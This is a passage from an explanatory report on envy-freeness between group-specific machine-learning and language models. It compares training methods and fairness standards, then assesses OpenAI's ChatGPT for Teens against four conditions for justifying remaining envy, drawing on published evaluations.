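Ustun and colleagues tested two versions of the algorithm. One trains classifiers by logistic regression. The other uses integer programming to find the linear classifier with the fewest training errors. It gives each training example a variable equal to 1 if the classifier gets it wrong and 0 otherwise, then searches for the weights that minimize the sum of these variables. The search often took minutes. The table shows the number of significant violations of envy-freeness or rationality on test data.

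| Prediction | Groups | Zafar and colleagues' method | Separate logistic regressions | Splitting, logistic regression | Splitting, fewest errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 12 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Sleep apnoea | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rearrest | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Lung cancer | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rearrest for a violent crime | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The version that minimises errors directly had no violations on any dataset, while the version with logistic regression had five in total, as many as training a separate logistic regression for each group. Minimising errors directly therefore seems to matter at least as much as splitting step by step. This is a problem for language models, for which direct minimisation isn't practical.

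The comparison may also be unfair to Zafar and colleagues' method, because the method protects the number of favourable decisions but the tests counted errors. The sleep apnoea test set had only about 126 people per group, which may be why no method had a significant violation there.

Avoiding violations sometimes meant giving up gains. On the rearrest data, separate logistic regressions improved accuracy by up to 11.5 points for one group but produced three violations. The version that minimises errors produced none, but its largest gain was 2.2 points. That version avoided this conflict on the sleep apnoea data, where it used only two models and improved accuracy by up to 30.8 points.

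The algorithm needs group labels during training and in use. With three yes-or-no attributes, a full run trains 22 models in addition to the generic one, although the developer uses at most eight. This would take little compute for reward models that are small add-ons to a shared model, but a lot for full policies. The earlier guarantee for training data applies only if every narrow group has its own model. On new data, the tests in step 5 make envy less likely but don't rule it out.

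### Learning the groups and the models together

A developer may not know which group each user belongs to, because the law forbids collecting the information or users prefer not to give it. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* presents an algorithm called DAFH for this case. It trains a classifier for each of K groups, where the developer chooses K, and at the same time trains a small neural network that assigns people to those groups according to their other features.

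DAFH searches for groups and classifiers that widen the margin by which each group's own classifier outperforms the generic model and the other groups' classifiers for that group. After some simplification, an error by a person's own classifier subtracts 2K − 1 points, where K is the number of groups (3 points with two groups), and an error by any other group's classifier adds 1 point. As with Zafar and colleagues' constraints, training can therefore reduce measured envy by making other groups' classifiers worse for a person. The network also tended to put most people in the same group, so DAFH adds a penalty for groups of unequal size.

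On five datasets with two learned groups, between 87% and 98% of people got a classifier that was at least as good for them as the generic model and the other group's classifier. Overall accuracy was 0.6 to 3.5 points higher than with the generic model. These results may be slightly optimistic, because the paper uses the settings that scored best on each dataset and doesn't describe any separate data for choosing them.

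The paper also reports no violations of envy-freeness or rationality on three of the datasets that Ustun and colleagues used, whereas their methods based on logistic regression had up to three violations. It omits their version that minimises errors, which also had none. The comparison is also uneven because two learned groups require only four tests, while 12 demographic groups with a model each require 144.

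DAFH also tests for envy between the groups it has learned, which can differ from groups such as men and women. On the rearrest data, one learned group contained a larger share of non-White men under 45, and the other a larger share of non-White women aged 25 to 45. Neither group envied the other, but that is little evidence of whether women as a whole would prefer the classifier that most men received. To find out, the developer would need the missing labels, at least for a test sample.

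DAFH does not guarantee envy-freeness even between the groups it learns. It adds up all the leads, so a large lead for one group can outweigh another's envy. The paper proves that leads on the training data will be close to those in the population, but the proof treats the groups and classifiers as if they did not depend on those data. The argument works for held-out data instead.

DAFH needs no group labels once deployed, but the developer has to run K models and the network that chooses between them. For language models, such a network could choose based on the user's prompts. It might then infer the user's religion or politics, which would undermine the privacy that leaving out the labels was meant to protect.

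### Distilling specialists into one model

Another way to avoid needing group labels in use is to train specialists and then teach a single model to imitate them, which is called distillation. *PAFO* does this for reward models in three stages:

1. Train a shared reward model on everyone's comparisons. Its input includes a learned code for each user and some answers that the user liked in the past.
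2. Train a copy of the shared model further on each minority group's comparisons, to produce a specialist for that group. The shared model itself serves as the majority's specialist.
3. Start from a minority specialist and train it on everyone's comparisons, so that it learns both from people's choices and from the specialist for each person's group.

Suppose the minority's specialist scores a chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, which means an 88% chance that the user prefers it. The final model learns to give that preference a probability close to 88%. For a majority user's comparison, it learns from the shared model's probability instead. The developer sets how much weight to give the specialists' probabilities relative to the users' choices.

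The table shows how often each reward model picked the answer that the simulated users preferred.

| | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward model | 56.67 | 87.88 | 31.47 | 78.76 |
| Shared model with user information | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Shared model, more weight on the minority | 73.33 | 90.12 | 72.73 | 76.38 |
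| Distilled model | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |
| Minority's specialist | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |

Compared with the standard reward model, the distilled model raised accuracy for the minority by 18 points on Personal-LLM and 43 points on DSP. Accuracy for the majority rose 3 points on Personal-LLM and almost didn't change on DSP. Most of the minority's improvement came from giving the model information about each user, while training specialists and distilling them added about 5 points on each dataset.

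Giving the minority's comparisons more weight in training is much simpler than distillation and did nearly as well for the minority. On Personal-LLM, it reached 73.33% accuracy and distillation reached 75.00%, a difference of five correct answers on the minority's test set of 300 comparisons. Distillation has a clearer advantage on DSP, where it didn't lower the majority's accuracy and the extra weight lowered it by 2 points.

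The minority would still be better off with its specialist, by 12 points on Personal-LLM and 8 on DSP. A developer who knows which users belong to the minority could give them that model, and the majority wouldn't envy them. *PAFO* objects that separate models cost more to store and run. This is less of a problem when the specialists are small add-ons to one language model, as they are in the paper's experiments.

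The stronger reason for distillation is that developers may not know which group a user belongs to. Training requires group labels, but once trained, the distilled model needs only the user's code and past choices. A new user has neither, and the experiments covered only users who also appeared in the training data.

Using a single model doesn't guarantee envy-freeness here, because its scores depend on the user's code and history. One group of users might do better with another group's codes and histories. The experiments didn't check for this, although checking would only require scoring each user's comparisons with other users' codes and histories. Distillation does reduce how much the majority dominates training.

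### Sharing data and collecting more

If a group is envious because it supplied too little data, the most direct remedy is to collect more from it. In the earlier example, limited data lowered the accuracy of a small group's model by 8 points and left an envy gap of 3 points, so the envy would disappear once the loss fell to 5 points. If the loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, the group needs (8/5)² = 2.56 times as many. A group with 1,000 comparisons would need about 1,560 more, which would cost about £3,500 at £2.25 each.

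This works only if limited data is the cause and the new comparisons come from people who are typical of the group.

Collecting more data can reduce a model's performance even when the examples are carefully chosen. Tan and colleagues tested a method that selects additional training examples by their expected effect on accuracy and fairness. Its overall performance was better than the generic model's in four of six comparisons on medical images, but worse in all four on photographs of faces.

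A cheaper option is to let the envious group's model learn from other groups' comparisons too. The developer could train group C's model to minimise

loss on group C's comparisons + w × loss on the other groups' comparisons,

with both losses added up over comparisons. If w is 0, this is ordinary separate training. If w is 1, all comparisons count equally, as they do for the generic model. The developer can try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out comparisons from group C.

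Groups can also share part of a model. In Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments, a shared layer helped most when the minority was small. Tan and colleagues gave all groups the features from a generic model and trained only the final classifier separately for each group. On the glaucoma images, with nearly equal numbers of men and women, this raised overall ranking accuracy from 81.6 to 84.4. On images of skin disease, where the groups were less balanced, it fell from 84.1 to 83.6 when patients were grouped by sex. Sharing can therefore still do harm. Ustun and colleagues make the same point about Dwork and colleagues' experiments with transfer learning, in which a small group's model also learns from other groups' data.

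Reassignment and further training work well together. The developer could copy group A's model, which already scores 74 for group C, and train the copy further on group C's comparisons. If the copy does worse than the original on held-out data, group C can use the original.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tried equalising the groups' sample sizes on their clinical datasets, but no remedy worked for every dataset and type of model.

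### Choosing a method

Each newly trained model adds a column to the cross-group table, and other groups may envy it. So it makes sense to finish any new training before reassigning models, because reassignment removes whatever measured envy is left. The table assumes that the developer will then check the result on fresh data.

| Method | When to use it | Group labels needed in use? | Models to run | Does it guarantee no envy? |
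|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassignment | A good model for the group already exists | Yes | No more than before, unless a group gets the generic model | Yes, on the data used to choose |
| Preference constraints (Zafar and colleagues) | Simple classifiers where everyone wants the same decision | Yes | One per group | No |
| Step-by-step splitting (Ustun and colleagues) | Many overlapping attributes and small models | Yes | One per group or fewer | Only on training data, with the fewest possible errors and a model for every group |
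| Learned groups (DAFH) | Group labels are unavailable | No | The chosen number of groups | No, and it considers only the learned groups |
| Distillation (*PAFO*) | Labels are available in training but not in use | No, but it needs each user's code and history | One | No |
| More data or shared data | The envious group supplied too little data | Yes | One per group | No, but it reduces one cause of envy |

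## What a finding of no envy guarantees, and when envy may be acceptable

If a set of models satisfies both envy-freeness and rationality, no group can do better on average by lying about its membership or keeping it private. Suriyakumar and colleagues state this guarantee as a proposition. It assumes that the models stay fixed. If the developer keeps training each model on the conversations of people who claim to belong to that model's group, false reports will also change the model that real members get.

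The guarantee matters most for information that is sensitive or takes time or money to provide, such as the result of a medical test. Someone who tells a screening tool that they have HIV, for example, could suffer if the information leaked. Suriyakumar and colleagues argue that a model that violates either condition is coercive, because the people it harms would not give the information truthfully if they had a choice.

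Meeting both conditions doesn't replace consent. In the first invented example, once group C has group A's model, groups A and B each gain 6 points over the generic model, but group C gains only 2. A member of group C who values their privacy at 3 points would reasonably choose not to disclose their group. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against treating the conditions as a "rubber stamp" for consent.

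### What people know about themselves

The proposition applies to people who know nothing about their own case except their group. In the earlier example with separate models for women and men, neither sex envied the other, but older women did 6 points better with the men's model. An older woman who knows this can gain by claiming to be a man.

People can find out which model suits them better by trying both. Suppose women's individual gains from switching to the men's model follow a bell curve with an average of −2 points and a standard deviation of 10. About 42% of women would then do better with the men's model. If every woman kept whichever model suited her better, the average gain across all women would be about 3 points.

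*Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback* (Patty and Penn, 2023) distinguishes between comparing groups before and after a person knows their own type, which is everything relevant about them apart from their group. People who ask whether it is better to be born rich or poor are comparing groups before knowing their type, while choosing between becoming a doctor or a lawyer is closer to comparing them after, because by then people know what they are like.

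Before knowing their type, people would compare being an average member of group g, with g's model, to being an average member of group h, with h's model. For nobody to prefer another group, V(g, g) = V(h, h) must hold for every pair of groups, which means that every group is served equally well (parity in results). Patty and Penn liken this comparison to the philosopher John Rawls's "original position", in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their place in society. They note that parity is often impossible when groups contain different mixes of types.

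People who know their type would compare how well each model serves someone exactly like them. Patty and Penn call an algorithm envy-free only if nobody of any type would prefer to be in another group. The usual test of envy between groups is in between, because it takes the group's mix of types as given but averages over it.

Patty and Penn consider their condition essentially equivalent to strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can gain by lying. But their definition assumes that when people change groups, the algorithm reads their behaviour as accurately as it reads the new group's. A user who lies to a chatbot about their group keeps their own dialect and habits, so a developer would have to test the other group's model on the user's own prompts to find out whether lying helps.

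They also prove that when there are only two possible decisions and people's preferences don't depend on their group, their condition is equivalent to a form of parity in which people who behave alike have the same chance of each decision, whatever their group. The equivalence can fail if there are more than two decisions or if the groups want different things. Both are true of group-specific language models, so avoiding envy between them doesn't generally require parity.

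People can also wish they belonged to another group after an algorithm has made its decision, because others may interpret the same decision differently depending on the person's group. If a "low risk" score is less reliable for one group of defendants, a judge who knows this may give less weight to a low score from that group. Patty and Penn call an algorithm prejudice-free if it gives nobody this reason to wish they were in another group, and argue that an algorithm generally can't be both prejudice-free and envy-free. Something similar could happen with language models if teachers distrusted essays from students whose version of the model was known to write whole assignments. The cross-group table wouldn't show this, because it measures only how well each model serves its users.

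### Bad models that nobody envies

The next table gives accuracy for two groups in two invented cases. In both, each group's own model is at least as accurate for that group as the generic model.

| | Group A, own model | Group A, B's model | Group B, own model | Group B, A's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad for everyone | 52 | 51 | 52 | 51 |
| Good for one group | 90 | 55 | 60 | 54 |

In the first case, all the models are barely better than guessing, but neither group envies the other. The developer could detect this problem by including a competitor's model in the comparison. The developer could also ask people to judge the same pairs twice, since a model can't be expected to predict their choices much more accurately than their own earlier choices do.

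The second case could arise if group A writes in English and group B in Swahili, and the developer put most of its effort into English. Group B has no use for an English model, so it doesn't envy group A. An envy test reveals least about groups whose needs are unlike everyone else's, because no other group's model shows what the developer could have done for them.

A test for envy can also fail to detect harm that a group's model does to people outside that group. In the first invented example, group B's own model scored 79 for group B, and group A's model scored 66. If these scores measured satisfaction, and group A's model began writing posts that insulted group B, B's satisfaction might fall by 10 points whichever model B used. The scores would then be 69 and 56, but the envy gap would still be −13.

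A model's value may also depend on who else has it. Patty and Penn give the example of a city that warns everyone about a hurricane at the same moment, which jams the roads out of town. If group A's model planned evacuation routes, giving group C a copy could make it less useful to group A. Removing envy would then harm group A, whereas it harmed no one in the earlier examples.

### Four standards applied to the same groups

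The table below lists five options for the three groups in the first invented example. The last two are new. One is a single model trained to serve the worst-off group as well as possible, and the other adds deliberate errors to group A's and group B's models.

| Option | Group A | Group B | Group C | Any envy? | Largest difference | No group worse off than with own models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
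| Own models | 82 | 79 | 70 | Yes | 12 | – |
| Generic model for everyone | 76 | 73 | 72 | No | 4 | No |
| Own models, but C gets A's | 82 | 79 | 74 | No | 8 | Yes |
| One model for the worst-off group | 75 | 75 | 75 | No | 0 | No |
| Own models, with errors added for A and B | 70 | 70 | 70 | No | 0 | No |

Envy-freeness rules out only the first option. Also requiring rationality rules out the last two, because group A would do better with the generic model. The argument for both conditions is the same as for Foley's original test, that they don't require comparing one group's satisfaction with another's.

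Giving group C a copy of group A's model is the only Pareto improvement on the current models, that is, the only change that makes at least one group better off and none worse off. When copying is free and groups don't affect one another, envy always means a Pareto improvement is available. One may also be available when there is no envy, since better training might still improve a group's model.

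No group has grounds to object to a Pareto improvement, but requiring every change to be one favours whichever arrangement comes first. If the developer had started with the model that scores 75 for everyone, group C could block a move to the third option because it would lose 1 point, even though group A would gain 7 and group B 4.

Both of the last two options satisfy parity, which gives no reason to prefer 75 for everyone to 70. Suriyakumar and colleagues object to using parity for personalization because a developer can equalize results by making the model worse for the groups it serves well. The case for parity is stronger when every group is entitled to the same thing, such as correct medical facts. Parity also doesn't depend on what a group has learned to put up with. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* applies parity selectively, so that an educational chatbot's advice could vary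 with a student's age but not with their gender.

Parity can hurt the group it is supposed to help if a regulator equalizes the wrong thing. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, give an example with two groups of loan applicants, all of whom would benefit equally from a loan. The bank lends only to people who are more than two-thirds likely to repay, so it lends to two-thirds of the first group and one-third of the second.

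The regulator wrongly assumes that loans benefit only people who will repay them, and requires equal approval rates among those people. The bank already approves everyone in the second group who will repay, because it can identify them perfectly, but only six-sevenths of those in the first. The most profitable way to comply is to reject some people in the second group who would repay. That group was already disadvantaged, and the share of it with a loan falls from 33% to 29%.

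Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their model if the regulator is right about which group is disadvantaged. Their results are about lending, but a rule that equalized language models' helpfulness could go wrong in the same way if one group cared more about privacy.

A developer that wanted to do the best it could for the worst-off group would choose the fourth option. Chakraborty and colleagues take this standard from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, and look for the policy π that maximises

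the lowest of V(g, π) over all groups g,

minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. At each step, their algorithm finds the group with the lowest score and trains the policy to do better for that group. Unlike parity, this standard never gives the developer a reason to make a better-off group's results worse unless doing so helps the worst-off.

They tested it on a language model with three pairs of simulated groups. When one group had ten times as many users as the other, the smaller group preferred answers from ordinary training on pooled feedback to the original model's answers only 45% to 46% of the time. It preferred the new method's answers to the original model's 56% to 60% of the time.

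That comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage, because the method appears to have been trained on equal numbers of users from both groups. Compared with ordinary training on equal numbers, it raised the win rate by 2 to 8 points for one group and by 1 to 2 points for the other. GPT-4 judged answers to only 50 prompts, so the smaller gains could be due to chance.

Focusing on the worst-off group can make results much worse for the other groups. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) reports that it lowers overall performance, while training on the average reward neglects the worst-off group. The paper's compromise gives every group some weight, and more to groups that have done badly so far. For example, a group with an average reward of 0.6 gets 2.7 times the weight of a group with 0.7. This improved the worst-off group's results by up to 28% over training on the average,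 and in most tests overall results were better than when training focused only on the worst-off group. The experiments used small language models, and used another model's predictions of survey answers in place of the groups' actual preferences.

Finding the worst-off group also requires a common scale, which the scores of separately trained reward models don't have.

These standards conflict less when each group can have its own model, because improving group C's model affects group A only by using part of the developer's budget. The developer could first use the envy test to assign its existing models, then spend its next training budget on the worst-off group.

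### Reasons for leaving envy in place

A developer may have a good reason not to give a group the model it would prefer. For example, a version for security researchers might explain how to exploit flaws in software, and other users might prefer it to their own. The developer can be right to withhold it from them because of the harm it could cause outsiders, which the envy gap doesn't measure. Safety limits shared by all versions don't create envy, so the developer needs to justify only the limits that differ.

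The law can also prevent a developer from removing envy. If it forbade assigning models by age or sex, the developer couldn't give older women the men's model, and their envy would remain. Ben-Porat and colleagues warn that forbidding the use of a sensitive attribute can harm the people it is meant to protect. They cite a study of US "ban the box" policies, which stop employers from seeing applicants' criminal records. These policies reduced minorities' chances of getting a job. A developer facing such a ban might be able to let everyone choose between the two models, which doesn't require knowing anyone's age or sex.

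Sometimes a group prefers another model because its members are poorly informed. They may like the other model's confident medical answers without realising that more of them are wrong. But a developer who overrules people's choices can make the same mistake as the regulator in the lending example. It is safer to tell the raters which answers were wrong and ask them to choose again. If they still prefer the other model, poor information doesn't explain the envy.

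Children are a harder case, because adults may restrict what children do even when the children understand the risks and object. A teenager might prefer a chatbot without limits on violent roleplay, and a developer could reasonably refuse to provide it.

All these reasons can also serve as excuses. A developer that spent little on its version for teenagers could blame every complaint on safety. To separate protection from neglect, the developer can add the protections to the other group's model and measure envy again. Let h\* be group h's model with only those protections added. Then

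E(g, h) = [V(g, h) − V(g, h\*)] + [V(g, h\*) − V(g, g)].

The first bracket is what group g loses because of the protections, and the second is what it loses for no stated reason. Suppose teenagers rate their own version 70, the adult version 80, and the adult version with protections 77. The protections account for 3 points of the 10-point envy gap, and the other 7 points suggest neglect.

A developer can reasonably leave envy in place if it meets four conditions:

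1. It says in advance what harm it wants to prevent and which protections it will use.
2. There is evidence that the protections reduce that harm.
3. The group no longer envies the other model once that model has the same protections.
4. People placed in the wrong group can get out of it.

### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a version of the chatbot for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI gives people this version automatically if they give an age in that range or if its software estimates that they are under 18. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software may consider the topics people discuss, the times of day they use the chatbot and how old their account is. No published study appears to have had teenagers compare the two versions, so it isn't known how many would prefer the adult one.

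OpenAI meets the first condition. It names risks such as self-harm, eating disorders and dangerous activities, and its protections include limits on sexual, romantic and violent roleplay. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) commits OpenAI to "put teen safety first, even when it may conflict with other goals". The American Psychological Association reviewed an early draft.

The evidence on whether the protections work is mixed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports on more than 4,000 prompts that testers sent from several kinds of account, about half before the launch and half after. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual roleplay. But when testers asked it to do their homework with the tutoring mode switched off, it completed all 80 assignments, up from about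 80% before the launch, though it usually suggested the tutoring mode first.

Support for teenagers in crisis seems to have got worse in some ways. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports results for prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and the share that referred the user to a specific medical or mental-health professional fell from 68% to 58%. But ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of tests, so the new version may not have caused these changes.

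Nobody appears to have published the comparison needed for the third condition. OpenAI should be able to make it fairly easily, because the institute describes ChatGPT for Teens as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate model. OpenAI could add the protections to the adult version and ask teenagers to compare the result with their own version. The under-18 evaluations it has begun to publish cover sensitive topics such as self-harm and violence, so they don't measure how well the teen version helps with chemistry homework.

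The crisis figures don't settle the matter either, because they compare teen accounts before and after the launch, not teen accounts with adult ones. If the adult version mentioned hotlines more often in response to the same prompts on the same days, that would suggest neglect of teens, since mentioning hotlines less often doesn't protect anyone.

OpenAI partly meets the fourth condition. It said in 2025 that it would use the teen version when it was unsure of someone's age, so some adults will be placed there by mistake. They can leave it by giving a verification company a live selfie or a government ID, but this means giving up some privacy.

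Where envy remains, some people will have a reason to lie about their group, even if the developer was right to leave the envy in place. Teenagers who prefer the adult version, for example, can enter a false date of birth when they sign up. The developer then needs another way to tell who belongs to the group. Fowler reports that testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults, mentioning puberty and middle-school homework and eventually saying that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version.
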